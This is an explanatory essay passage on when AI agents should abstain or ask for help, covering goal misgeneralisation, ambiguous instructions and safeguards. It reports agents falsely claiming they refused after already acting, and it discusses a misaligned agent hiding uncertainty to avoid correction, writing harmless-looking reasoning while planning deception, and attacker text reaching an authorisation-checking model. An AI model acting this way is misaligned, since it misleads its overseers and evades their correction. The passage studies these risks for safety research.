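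A program outside the model checks that required fields are present, and no prompt can make it skip that check. The authorisation check is weaker because it uses another language model. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend showing that model only the user's message, but in their experiment it read the full conversation, so an attacker's text there could reach it too.

### What counts as outside the training data?

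The coffee robot's training support consists of tables with mugs and ingredients. What counts as training support is much less clear for a model trained on most public text. If the training distribution is whatever process produces public text, it gives some probability to almost any sentence, so an agent that refused everything outside its support would hardly ever refuse. If only the collected documents count, nearly every long conversation is new, and the agent would refuse almost everything.

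Using only the later, specialised training data gives a narrower boundary, but the earlier text covers much of what lies outside it. Plaut considers the choice of definition a key obstacle to studying goal misgeneralisation in language models. To his knowledge, researchers had demonstrated such misgeneralisation only in video games.

The failures in AgentAbstain suggest that unfamiliarity may be the wrong test for when these agents should abstain. Cancelled flights and conflicting documents are common in public text. These cases are difficult because the instructions and the evidence don't determine what to do.

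The idea behind the disagreement rule is still useful here if each hypothesis is a possible reading of the request. Suppose a manager tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus" and the company employs two Sarahs. The two readings lead to different payments, so the agent should ask. If both readings led to the same action, it could go ahead. But this approach has no guarantee, because nobody can list every reasonable reading in advance. The model would have to generate the list itself, and it might leave out the reading the manager intended.

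### When the model may not be honest

All these methods become less reliable if the model has a reason to hide its uncertainty. A misaligned agent might avoid asking for help because the mentor could stop or correct it. It could also ask about harmless matters and act confidently on the ones it wants to control. Plaut replies that the method is meant for use during training, including any training that continues after deployment, and that an agent unsure of its true objective has a reason to ask.

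This reply explains why an agent trained in the right way would ask, but developers would still need to know that the training had worked. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the training environment fits two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. "Ask whenever you are unsure" and "ask whenever the trainers would expect it" can lead to identical behaviour in training, but to different behaviour when the agent is unsure and the trainers cannot tell. An agent that had learned the second goal could then fail to ask, which is itself a case of the goal misgeneralisation that the method is meant to handle.

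Plaut describes the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a critical distribution shift and warns that an agent could write harmless-looking reasoning while planning to deceive.

An agent can make false claims about its actions even without a hidden aim. In 2.6 percent of the AgentAbstain runs where the agent should have abstained, it claimed to have refused when it had already acted or, on tasks that only required a report, had already delivered the report. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10 percent of such runs on tasks that involved changing something. Liu and colleagues detected most of these cases by comparing the agent's final message with a record of its actions.

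Some safeguards don't depend on the agent's honesty. A separate program could send a random 1 percent of the agent's proposed actions to a mentor, however confident the agent appears. If the mentor recognised harmful proposals, these checks would have a more than 99 percent chance of exposing an agent that made 500 of them, but only a 1 percent chance of catching a single harmful action.
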